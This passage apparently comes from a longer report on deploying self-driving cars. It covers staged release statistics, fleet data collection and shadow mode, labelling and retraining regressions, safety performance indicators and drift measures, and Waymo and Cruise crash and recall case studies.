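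Koopman and Wagner, in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), accept that manufacturers will have to decide on release before they have enough data on deaths. They would allow a release if a practicable amount of testing, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture give good reason to expect the car to be safe. Because this leaves more uncertainty at release, the manufacturer must commit to stricter monitoring. The manufacturer defines safety performance indicators, each a measured quantity with a threshold. Crossing the threshold shows that a claim in the safety case is false. For example, a threshold might limit how often the car detects a pedestrian too late to brake gently.

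This position is stricter on manufacturers than the argument about lives lost by waiting, because it requires a way to discover mistakes as well as an expected benefit. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot easily measure a company's safety culture or its willingness to stop. In Tempe, the operator whom Uber relied on to catch the car's errors was not watching the road. A commitment is more credible if the thresholds are public and a regulator can enforce them.

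Another objection is that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have not consented to the system's use, whereas buyers can read about it and decide whether to use it. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. In a medical trial, researchers would normally need each participant's informed consent, even if the new drug were likely to save lives overall.

Defenders of early release can reply that nobody consents to sharing the road with newly licensed drivers either, although new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Society accepts this risk through its laws. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a weakness in a network affects the whole fleet rather than one car, and the company earns money from the release.

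The total number of deaths can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose a system reduces total deaths from 100 to 90 by making occupants safer, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. The consent objection gives a strong reason to leave the release decision to a public authority and to count harm to people outside the car separately. It does not rule out every release with incomplete evidence, because the same reasoning would rule out much ordinary driving. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates.

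### Releasing in stages

A manufacturer can limit the harm from a wrong decision by releasing the function to a few cars first. The zero-failure bound shows how fast the release may grow. After n miles without a death, the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If the next stage is k times as long, the expected number of deaths in it is therefore at most

(3/n) · kn = 3k

A stage as long as all the driving so far could be expected to cause up to three deaths, and one ten times as long up to thirty. The true numbers are probably much lower for a carefully tested car. But a million miles without a death rules out only death rates above 275 times the human rate, so manufacturers have to rely on injuries, crashes and near misses at first.

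Smaller stages also limit the harm done while the manufacturer investigates. If a million cars have five times the death rate of human drivers, about 45 people die in the 30 days before the manufacturer switches the function off. With 10,000 cars, the expected number is 0.45.

The manufacturer should decide before each stage which results would stop it. Halting at the first death would eventually stop even an excellent system. Suppose it halts instead if at least seven people die within 275 million miles:

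| True death rate | Expected deaths | Probability of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human rate | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| The human rate | 3 | 3% |
| Twice the human rate | 6 | 39% |
| Five times the human rate | 15 | 99% |

The rule reliably detects a very dangerous system, but it misses one twice as dangerous as human drivers more than half the time. A lower threshold would detect more of these but would also stop good systems more often. Injury counts can reveal smaller differences in safety, because human drivers would cause about 212 reported injuries over that distance and a system twice as dangerous would cause about 424.

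The choice of cars also matters. A manufacturer that first releases the function in a sunny city with wide roads learns little about snow. If it instead chooses 10,000 cars at random from a million and compares them with the rest during the same weeks, both groups meet similar weather and traffic. This removes much of the uncertainty about the human benchmark, provided that owners use the function in similar places. The comparison is slow for rare events because 10,000 cars drive about two million miles a week, and human drivers would cause one or two reported injuries over that distance.

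### Evidence after a software update

Every correction to the network creates a slightly different system. Discarding all the earlier miles would restart the test with each update, while counting them all would let a manufacturer replace the entire network and keep its safety record. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the earlier miles count only in part.

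In addition to their confidence in the old version, engineers state how confident they are that the new one is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was just enough to claim the human rate with 90% initial confidence. To make the same claim for the new version, the car must drive the following distance without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles |
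|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt about the new version requires 19 million miles of driving. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more driving than the old one needed from the beginning. This surprising result arises because the old version started with 90% confidence that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers, whereas the engineers have claimed only that the new version is probably no worse. If they can justify the same 90% confidence for the new version, they can assess it from scratch with 69 million miles.

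A very long clean record for the old version can even increase the distance the new version must drive to show that it is safe. In the least favourable case, the record shows only that the old version was exceptionally safe, and the update may have undone that. The same formulas apply when unchanged software moves to another city, but the confidence then refers to how similar the roads are.

Test scores alone can hardly justify 99% confidence in a retrained network. Developers can raise that confidence by comparing the old and new versions image by image, as they do after compressing a network. They can also limit the change, for example by updating a map and leaving the network alone.

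The time needed to drive the remaining distance depends on the size of the fleet. A hundred test cars would need almost eight years to drive 170 million miles, and the version being tested would be obsolete by then. A million customers' cars would need about six days, so a manufacturer with a large fleet can collect new evidence after every update. But each time, other road users bear the risk that the new version is worse.

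## How does field monitoring work, from the vehicle to the corrected network?

A million customer cars drive ten billion miles a year, but those miles help the manufacturer only if someone finds the few seconds in which the network failed. Engineers then have to work out the cause, correct the network and check that the correction has not made anything else worse.

Suppose a detector often misses pedestrians in bulky carnival costumes, the manufacturer doesn't know this, and a car meets such a pedestrian once every 10 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, test cars that drive a million miles before release have a 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, chance of meeting at least one, so the manufacturer will probably release the car without encountering the problem. After release, the fleet meets about 1,000 costumed pedestrians a year. If the manufacturer's rules for selecting recordings catch a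 fifth of these encounters, it receives about 200 recordings a year. With the same rules, it has an 18% chance of receiving at least one recording in a year of a condition that occurs once in 10 billion miles.

### What the car saves

A fleet produces too much sensor data to upload all of it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) puts the output of its project's sensors at about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. At that rate, the fleet would produce more than 500 million terabytes a year. The car therefore overwrites its sensor data after a short time unless one of the manufacturer's selection rules applies.

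The simplest rule saves a clip after a collision or hard braking, but it can miss even crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that Tesla largely learns only of crashes involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, that set off an airbag, a belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Tesla may also not receive the data if the car has no mobile coverage or the crash damages its antenna. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers to report crashes.

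Cars can also save a clip when the driver takes over. If the driver brakes for the costumed pedestrian, the clip records the failure even though nobody is hurt. But drivers also take over to leave the motorway or because they feel like driving. If they did so once every 20 miles, the fleet would save 500 million clips a year, far too many for people to review.

Another rule checks for disagreement between sensors or networks. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, several perception networks run in parallel. If one network's object list differs too much from the others, a voting program excludes that network, and the car records the raw sensor data and the conflicting lists. The voting rule fails if all the networks miss the same person, and camera and lidar networks do this more often than they would if their errors were independent. A second monitor checks for objects unlike the training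 data. When it finds one, the car starts recording and switches to a simple lidar program, which groups neighbouring measurement points and fits shapes to them, such as a cylinder for a pedestrian, which may still fit a person in a costume.

Alarms from a runtime monitor can start a recording too. In one scene that Yang and Wang simulated, a car turned into low sun and its detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had vanished without leaving the monitored area. Their framework logs the image, the network's output and the broken rule for later retraining. But monitors raise far too many false alarms for a car to upload every clip, so the car has to rank the alarms and keep only the most unusual.

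### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a network runs in the car without steering or braking, and a program compares the network's output with what the driver did. Suppose the driver sees the costumed pedestrian and brakes at 3 m/s², while the network plans to continue at constant speed. A rule that saves every clip in which the planned and actual accelerations differ by more than 2 m/s² would save this one.

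The program can also compare a prediction with what happened next. *Sure about that?*, a forum post about a Tesla investor presentation, describes a network that predicts whether a car in the next lane will cut in. About three seconds later, a program checks whether it did. The car's actual behavior is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the clip.

The chipmaker NVIDIA, a supplier to Tesla, wrote in 2021 that Tesla logged the mistakes of its shadow networks and had collected about a million ten-second clips, totaling 1.5 petabytes. This is a company claim, and the size of the collection doesn't show what share of a network's mistakes it contains.

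A disagreement also does not show whether the driver or the network was right. A driver may slow down to look for a house number, and no camera records that reason. If the driver and the network both overlook the pedestrian, there is no disagreement, so the car saves no data.

As in tests on recorded images, small steering errors by the shadow network never add up, because the driver keeps the car on course.

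Takeovers and comparisons with the driver both require a driver. If these two rules produce 120 of the 200 recordings, a driverless fleet would send only the other 80, although its cars have nobody on board to correct the error.

### Pedestrians who leave no trace

In most encounters, none of these rules applies. The costumed pedestrian waits at the kerb, and the car drives past without detecting them. This is a silent failure, because the network's output is wrong but nothing in the car indicates the error. It matters because the next costumed pedestrian may step into the road. In the example, 800 of the 1,000 encounters a year leave no recording. If none of the rules is triggered by costumed pedestrians, the manufacturer receives no recordings of them, however large its fleet.

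One remedy is to relabel a clip using its later images. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h first detects a standing pedestrian at 15 metres. Two seconds earlier, the car was about 43 metres away, and the person must already have been there. A program can therefore mark the 20 images in between as misses. The car can apply the same idea while driving by saving a clip whenever it first detects an object at short range and nothing nearby could have hidden it. Neither method works if the detector never finds the person.

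Manufacturers can also run a larger network in a data centre. Motional, a developer of driverless cars, points out that such a network doesn't have to work in real time, so it can have more capacity and combine lidar or radar measurements over a longer period. It may find a pedestrian the car's network missed, but only in clips the car has uploaded.

To find silent failures, the manufacturer could also upload random clips. If each of the million cars sent one random ten-second clip a day, and the cars averaged 25 miles per hour, the clips would cover 0.25% of the driving. They would include only two or three of the 1,000 encounters a year, and at the size of Tesla's clips they would total 1.5 petabytes a day. Random clips are much more useful for measuring common failures, because no rule determines which ones are sent. A larger network trained on the same images may have the same blind spot.

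Other people and devices can report what the car did not record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through its data connection. Aslam and colleagues mention research in which roadside sensors and other connected vehicles check an automated car, and they consider these checks a useful extra layer where available.

Roadside cameras could also help the manufacturer estimate how much it misses. If cameras at a few junctions record 30 encounters with costumed pedestrians, and the fleet's rules caught six of them, the rules catch about a fifth of such encounters. With so few encounters, the true share could be anywhere between about 8% and 39%, and the estimate assumes that these junctions are typical. Reports from the public are even less systematic, because a pedestrian who has to jump aside may not know that software was driving, or whom to tell.

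### Upload and privacy

The car sends saved clips over a mobile network or Wi-Fi, and they contain more than the manufacturer needs. A clip may show faces, number plates and the front of the owner's house. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, lists location, time of day, speed and steering angle among the data that a car can send with its images. A series of such clips can reveal where the owner lives and works, even if the manufacturer removes their name.

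Owners can at least read a contract before they agree. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) is written for passers-by who have seen one of the company's test cars, which Tesla describes as clearly marked. But a passer-by cannot tell whether a customer's car is about to save a clip.

Manufacturers can blur faces and number plates, but a pedestrian detector trained on blurred faces may perform differently on unblurred ones. Blurring also protects unusual people least, because neighbours can recognise a wheelchair user on a particular street without seeing a face, and field monitoring is meant to collect such rare cases. A car can analyse images on board and send only counts, which is better for privacy but leaves engineers without images of what went wrong. Deleting clips after a few months protects the people in them but removes test cases that developers would need for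 later versions of the network.

### Labelling and diagnosis

Once the clips arrive, people and programs have to label them with the correct answers. If a million clips arrived each day and each took a person one minute to label, the manufacturer would need about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. Manufacturers therefore automate much of this work.

According to CleanTechnica (2021), Tesla collects clips of 45 seconds to a minute from customers' cars and its own. Its computers run many networks on each clip, and another program combines the results with position and motion data to produce labels. Electrek (2021) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who led this work at Tesla, as calling some new networks "too raw to run in the car" but suitable for automatic labelling. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports from a Tesla talk that the company also used human labellers and radar measurements from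 older cars.

Automatic labels are most likely to be wrong in the cases that field monitoring is meant to catch. If the labelling network also fails to recognise a costumed pedestrian, it labels the scene as an empty kerb, and retraining on that label teaches the car's network to miss such people more often. Human reviewers therefore have to check at least the clips in which a driver or another sensor reacted to something missing from the label.

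Engineers must then notice that the 200 clips share a cause, although the cars saved them under different rules and they are mixed in with millions of others. They can group clips that produce similar activations in the network, or search for repeated complaints from labellers. A correct label does not reveal the cause, and many carnival clips show darkness, crowds and street lighting as well as costumes. If engineers blame the darkness, they will collect night images of people in ordinary clothes and leave the weakness in place. They can test the explanation by simulating the same costume by day and ordinary clothes at night.

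Poor labels can prevent a diagnosis even after serious crashes. While investigating crashes in poor visibility with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, NHTSA wrote that Tesla had described data and labelling limitations that prevented the crashes from being identified and analysed uniformly. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* adds that there may therefore be more such crashes than Tesla has reported.

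### Searching the fleet for more examples

Once engineers know what they are looking for, they no longer have to wait for a driver to brake. Karpathy's patent describes how a manufacturer can search its fleet for a particular object or situation:

1. Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples.
2. They train a small classifier to recognise them. Its input is not the image itself but values from an inner layer of the network that already runs in the cars, so it needs little computing time.
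3. They send the classifier to the cars over a wireless connection, without changing the driving software.
4. Each car scores its images and saves those above a threshold. Filters can limit this, for example to one clip every 30 minutes or to the moments after a driver takes over.
5. The cars upload the clips, and people label them for retraining.

The patent gives cobblestone roads as an example and claims that collection could begin within minutes. It describes a design and does not show that Tesla uses every part of that design. Dynamically Typed, a secondary source, reports Tesla's claim that it had 221 such triggers in its fleet in 2021.

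This method can find silent failures because it selects images by costume rather than by signs of trouble. If the classifier recognised 80% of costumed pedestrians, the manufacturer would receive about 800 recordings a year instead of 200. But somebody must first discover the condition, and the inner layer must respond differently to a costume than to its surroundings. False matches are also a problem. At ten images a second and an average of 25 miles per hour, the fleet processes about 14 trillion images a year. If the classifier wrongly selected one in a million, it would save 14 million useless clips alongside the 800 useful ones.

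### Retraining and regressions

Developers add the new recordings to the training data and train a new version. Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, describe this step for a simulated parking system at the supplier DENSO. Its detector usually failed to recognise animals, which were missing from its training data. A runtime monitor raised the risk level and stopped the car. Engineers can then collect animal images and retrain the detector. Esen and Liao expect the next version to detect animals, but they don't report testing how well it does so or whether it is worse at detecting people.

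The second question matters because retraining changes weights that the network also uses for everything else. Developers can check for this by running the old and new versions on the same images. In an invented test with 100,000 pedestrians, the results might be:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects** | 98,600 | 400 |
| **Old version misses** | 500 | 500 |

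The new version reduces the number of misses from 1,000 to 900, but it misses 400 people whom the old one detected. Engineers call such a new failure a regression. If most of the 400 are children, the manufacturer should not release the update.

Regressions can also cause false detections. A network that has learned to recognise people in bear costumes may classify an inflatable advertising figure as a pedestrian, and the car then brakes unnecessarily. Developers can add such figures to the training data as counterexamples if they anticipate them.

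A manufacturer should therefore keep every failure it has corrected as a permanent test. Developers must also hold back some of the new recordings for testing. If they train on 150 of the 200 and the network misses nothing in the other 50, they can conclude only that its miss rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. All clips of the same parade must go into the same set, training or test, to avoid data leakage. NVIDIA wrote that Tesla repeats the difficult scenarios until the network makes no mistakes, so a perfect score on those scenarios is weak evidence of how the network will handle new ones.

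Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that UL 4600 requires manufacturers to mitigate the risks of software updates. But no fixed set of tests can rule out a regression, because the new version may fail under a condition that nobody has recorded. Developers also have to retest the new network together with its runtime monitor.

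### Releasing the correction

Before the new version drives, the manufacturer can run it in shadow mode while the old version controls the car. A program compares the two versions' object lists and saves the clips in which they differ. Shadow mode also works in driverless cars, and it tests the new version on 27 million miles of real traffic a day. Engineers still need to label the differences to find out which version was right.

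The manufacturer then installs the update in a small part of the fleet. A first group of 10,000 cars would reveal a common new fault quickly, but it would encounter fewer than one costumed pedestrian a month. With a fifth of those encounters recorded, the manufacturer would wait about six months on average for a single clip. A staged release is therefore useful for catching frequent regressions, but not for checking whether the original repair works.

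The manufacturer also has to know which cars have the update. NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility includes an update Tesla made to the software that detects when a camera's view has deteriorated. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA identified if it had been installed in time. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the agency planned to examine both questions and whether the update works. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for further data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

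Mixing data from different software versions can hide a regression. Suppose the old version brakes without reason twice per million miles and the new one six times, but only a tenth of the fleet has the new version. The fleet average is 2.4, which looks like a small fluctuation. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires manufacturers to record which version each measurement comes from.

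Until a correction is ready, the manufacturer can restrict the function. Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses that range from lowering the speed and excluding areas to, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. If the loop from the first recording to the update takes four months, the fleet encounters more than 300 additional costumed pedestrians while still running the old network.

### Safety performance indicators

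Manufacturers need to notice when the safety case no longer holds, even before they know why. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), each with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. According to *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, a 1% rate of missed detections on one camera is not an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and the safety case's claims.

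Suppose the safety case claims that the car detects pedestrians in its path early enough to brake gently. A car travelling at speed v that first detects a pedestrian at distance d must brake at

v²/(2d)

At 50 km/h, the required deceleration is 2.4 m/s² for a first detection at 40 metres and 4.8 m/s² for one at 20 metres. Engineers might count every first detection that requires more than 3 m/s² and set the threshold at two per million miles, or about 55 events a day across the whole fleet. If the cars report 90 in one day, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the claim is false for that day's conditions. Engineers then have to find the cause and respond, even if nobody was hurt.

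Rare events are harder to judge. Safe Autonomy uses the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the budget allows, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history. If the fleet has driven 20 million kilometres, a car that exactly meets the budget has an 18% chance of at least one incident, but only a 1.8% chance of two or more. One incident is therefore a reason to investigate, and two are strong evidence that the budget is wrong.

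Collision counts are lagging indicators because they reveal a problem only after harm has occurred. Late detections and unexpected activations of a safety mechanism are leading indicators. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It is difficult to show that a leading indicator predicts harm, and Ratiu and colleagues add that its warning may come too late for engineers to respond.

Silent failures also affect SPIs. The count of late detections does not include pedestrians the car never detected, so an update that turned some late detections into complete misses would lower the count while making the car more dangerous. Ratiu and colleagues note that a claim can be false even though no threshold has been crossed. They propose indicators that monitor the SPIs, for example by counting losses that no lower-level indicator had predicted. This can reveal a missing indicator, but only after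 something has gone wrong.

### Detecting drift across the fleet

Selection rules look for individual events, but distribution shift can also build up gradually, for example as winter begins. Engineers can detect such drift by comparing the distribution of field data with that of the training data, without labelling any images. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max |F_train(x) − F_field(x)|

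F(x) is the share of images in which some quantity, such as brightness, is at most x. In this invented example, each image has one of four brightness levels:

| Brightness at most | Training images | Field images in winter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 100 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| 150 | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest difference is 25 percentage points, so D is 0.25. The Wasserstein distance is the whole area between the two curves, which here is 50 · (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.10), or 27.5 brightness levels. This is also how much darker the field images are on average.

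Setting an alarm threshold is harder than calculating the distance. With 1,000 independent images in each group, a D above about 0.06 is unlikely to be due to chance. With a million in each group, the limit is about 0.002, so the difference between a fleet's data and the training data will almost always be statistically significant. Engineers need labelled examples to learn which differences make the network worse.

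In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested whether the distance predicts accuracy on driving images. They cut individual objects out of nuImages, a public dataset with 93,000 labelled scenes, and trained a network to sort them into 23 classes. They then calculated five statistical distances between the training and test images of each class. The network classified 91% of test objects correctly on average but only 76% of road barriers, which also had a notably large distance. The team suspects that the objects in this class look too different from one another. They conclude that accuracy and distance are correlated, and that a car could use the distance to detect drift by itself.

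The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion. The researchers divided the held-out images at random, so the test contained no drift, and they compared different classes rather than the same class before and after a change. In one sentence of their discussion, they even write that the distance is greater when accuracy is better. They set no alarm threshold, and their program was too slow to run while driving. A fleet-wide analysis in a data centre would not need that speed, but field images have no labels. Engineers would therefore have to sort objects by the network's own classifications, and a missed pedestrian would not appear in any class.

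Statistical distances also cannot reveal the costumed pedestrian. If each encounter lasts five seconds, only about three or four images in a billion show such a pedestrian, so they can change D by at most about 0.000000004. A stronger test of the method would use recordings from before and after a real change, such as a new season or another country, and check whether the distance rises before the accuracy falls.

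## What have vehicles on the road revealed so far?

Manufacturers rarely publish the results of their own field monitoring. In the United States, however, outsiders can study crash reports and recall filings. Researchers use the crash reports to calculate crash rates, and manufacturers must describe the defect and its remedy in each recall filing. Much of this record concerns Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers, but they have repeatedly broken traffic rules in ways that crash rates do not show.

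### Crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. In September, Waymo published a comparison with human drivers that covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% |
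| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

The first row corresponds to 841 fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 185, and human drivers would have had about 1,030 over the same distance. Accounting only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Serious crashes are much rarer, so their rate is less certain. If human drivers would have had 50 and Waymo's cars had 3, the reduction would be 94%, but the interval would run from 82% to 99%. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives the same reason for tracking minor collisions first.

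The human benchmark matters as much as the crash count. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and counts every crash regardless of fault. It also uses a "dynamic" benchmark, which adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their average is 4, but a fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with 5.2. Waymo (2025) publishes files of its mileage by location, its crashes and the benchmark figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

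The benchmark on Waymo's safety page covers only surface streets, so the comparison is weak evidence about freeways, where several of the failures described below occurred.

Earlier studies found reductions of similar size. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 7.1 million miles with human benchmarks in 2024, and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. They extended the study to 56.7 million miles in 2025, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against drivers of the newest cars,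 which have modern assistance systems, so the newer equipment of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Suppose human drivers have 40 intersection crashes and 60 others, and an ADS has 4 and 18 over the same distance. The share of intersection crashes falls from 40% to 18%. A researcher could calculate these shares without knowing the distance, but they wouldn't show that the total fell from 100 to 22. The method can therefore support Waymo's results by crash type but not its overall crash rate. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the company's claim to be safer than human drivers.

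Waymo's results do not generalize to other companies. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million miles, fewer than the human drivers. Its competitor Cruise had 59 under its pilot permit and 64 under its deployment permit, more than the human drivers. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 miles in total, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

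In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software did not recognise that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her along. The manoeuvre was meant to minimise risk but increased the harm. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

### Recent changes and deaths

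A cumulative crash rate changes slowly after a new fault appears. Waymo's total mileage rose from about 220 million miles in March 2026 to 270 million in June, so those three months account for almost a fifth of the total. If the injury-crash rate had doubled during that time, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

Waymo's death rate cannot yet be compared with that of human drivers. At the US average for 2025, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, and a fleet with the same death rate would still have about a 20% chance of causing one or none. The US average also includes rural roads and other places where Waymo's taxis don't operate, and the company has changed its software many times over those miles. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, which gives it enough crashes for a comparison but does not show whether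 the reduction in that combined group also holds for deaths alone.

### Stopped school buses

A recall of driving software is usually fixed by an update, and the cars often stay on the road. Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned how its cars behaved around school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus, close to students who were getting off.

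In September 2025, a local television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car passing a school bus. NHTSA opened its investigation in October after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo, however, says its own field monitoring found the first known event, which it dates to 22 September in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for the Atlanta incident. Waymo does not give a location, so it's unclear whether the company and the television station found the same event.

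In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which their cars passed stopped buses, and traced it to a software release dated 20 August. Nobody had been hurt, so the rate had worked as a safety performance indicator should. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. Testing the prediction and the yielding feature separately might not have revealed this regression, because the failure came from how they interacted.

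Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, based on the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused.

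The correction did not stop all the violations. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, Austin's school police describe a car that passed a bus on 1 December after the bus's red lights had been flashing for almost a minute. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that Austin's bus cameras recorded at least 22 cases during the school year, the latest on 19 December. The NTSB is investigating a further incident on 12 January 2026, along with similar ones.

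In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Fewer citations are encouraging, but NHTSA would also need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus to calculate a failure rate.

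The later incidents may have a different cause. The recall concerned cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on too early. In the 19 December incident, the car apparently slowed but never fully stopped. Waymo and the school district also recorded different patterns of bus lights together, which suggests that the company was checking how well its cars recognise them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six incidents in Atlanta since May, and the August release could not explain any that happened before it.

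### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's safety committee met the day after the last of these events and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its fleet responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

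Waymo did not say in the filing how it learned of these events. Its quick reaction suggests it had data from the cars, but other people had also noticed. A passenger told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that in May his car had sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit.

In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo said that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning failure and the second a perception failure, but Waymo did not specify which applied to which car. To address both, it improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority, and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and completed the update four days later.

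The recall filings of November 2026 list new events starting on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway driving had resumed. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that by 6 November, eight cars had entered lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but three more cars entered a closed area on 9 November, and the company added more restrictions. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways.

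Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US and filed another recall. It was still working on the remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

New events followed the April measures, the June update and the first restriction in November. The closures varied, from signs on a ramp to cones and a police car slowing the traffic, so a car that handled one kind could still fail at another. A summer without new events was therefore weak evidence that the repair had worked. None of the autumn events caused a collision, so the injury statistics could not have revealed the problem.

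### A flooded road and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It identified the water as potentially impassable, slowed down and drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo did not state who first noticed the incident, but an operator would be unlikely to miss the loss of a car.

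The software recognised the danger but treated slowing down as a sufficient response. The same day, Waymo used operational controls and map changes to restrict its service in places and weather with a higher risk of flooding. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described this as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. A company that owns all its cars can narrow the ODD within hours, long before it corrects the software. But the restriction relies on accurate flood forecasts, because a car outside the restricted area can still make the same mistake.

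On 8 May, another Waymo car reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove on and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account from the recall filing. The crash revealed the failure, although it is unclear from the reports who alerted the company.

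The car had interpreted the signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Checking individual images could not reveal this error, because the correct action depended on what the car had detected earlier. The software in the Tempe crash had a related weakness because it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the Waymo crash. It is too soon to tell whether the correction works.

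### Tesla's driver assistance

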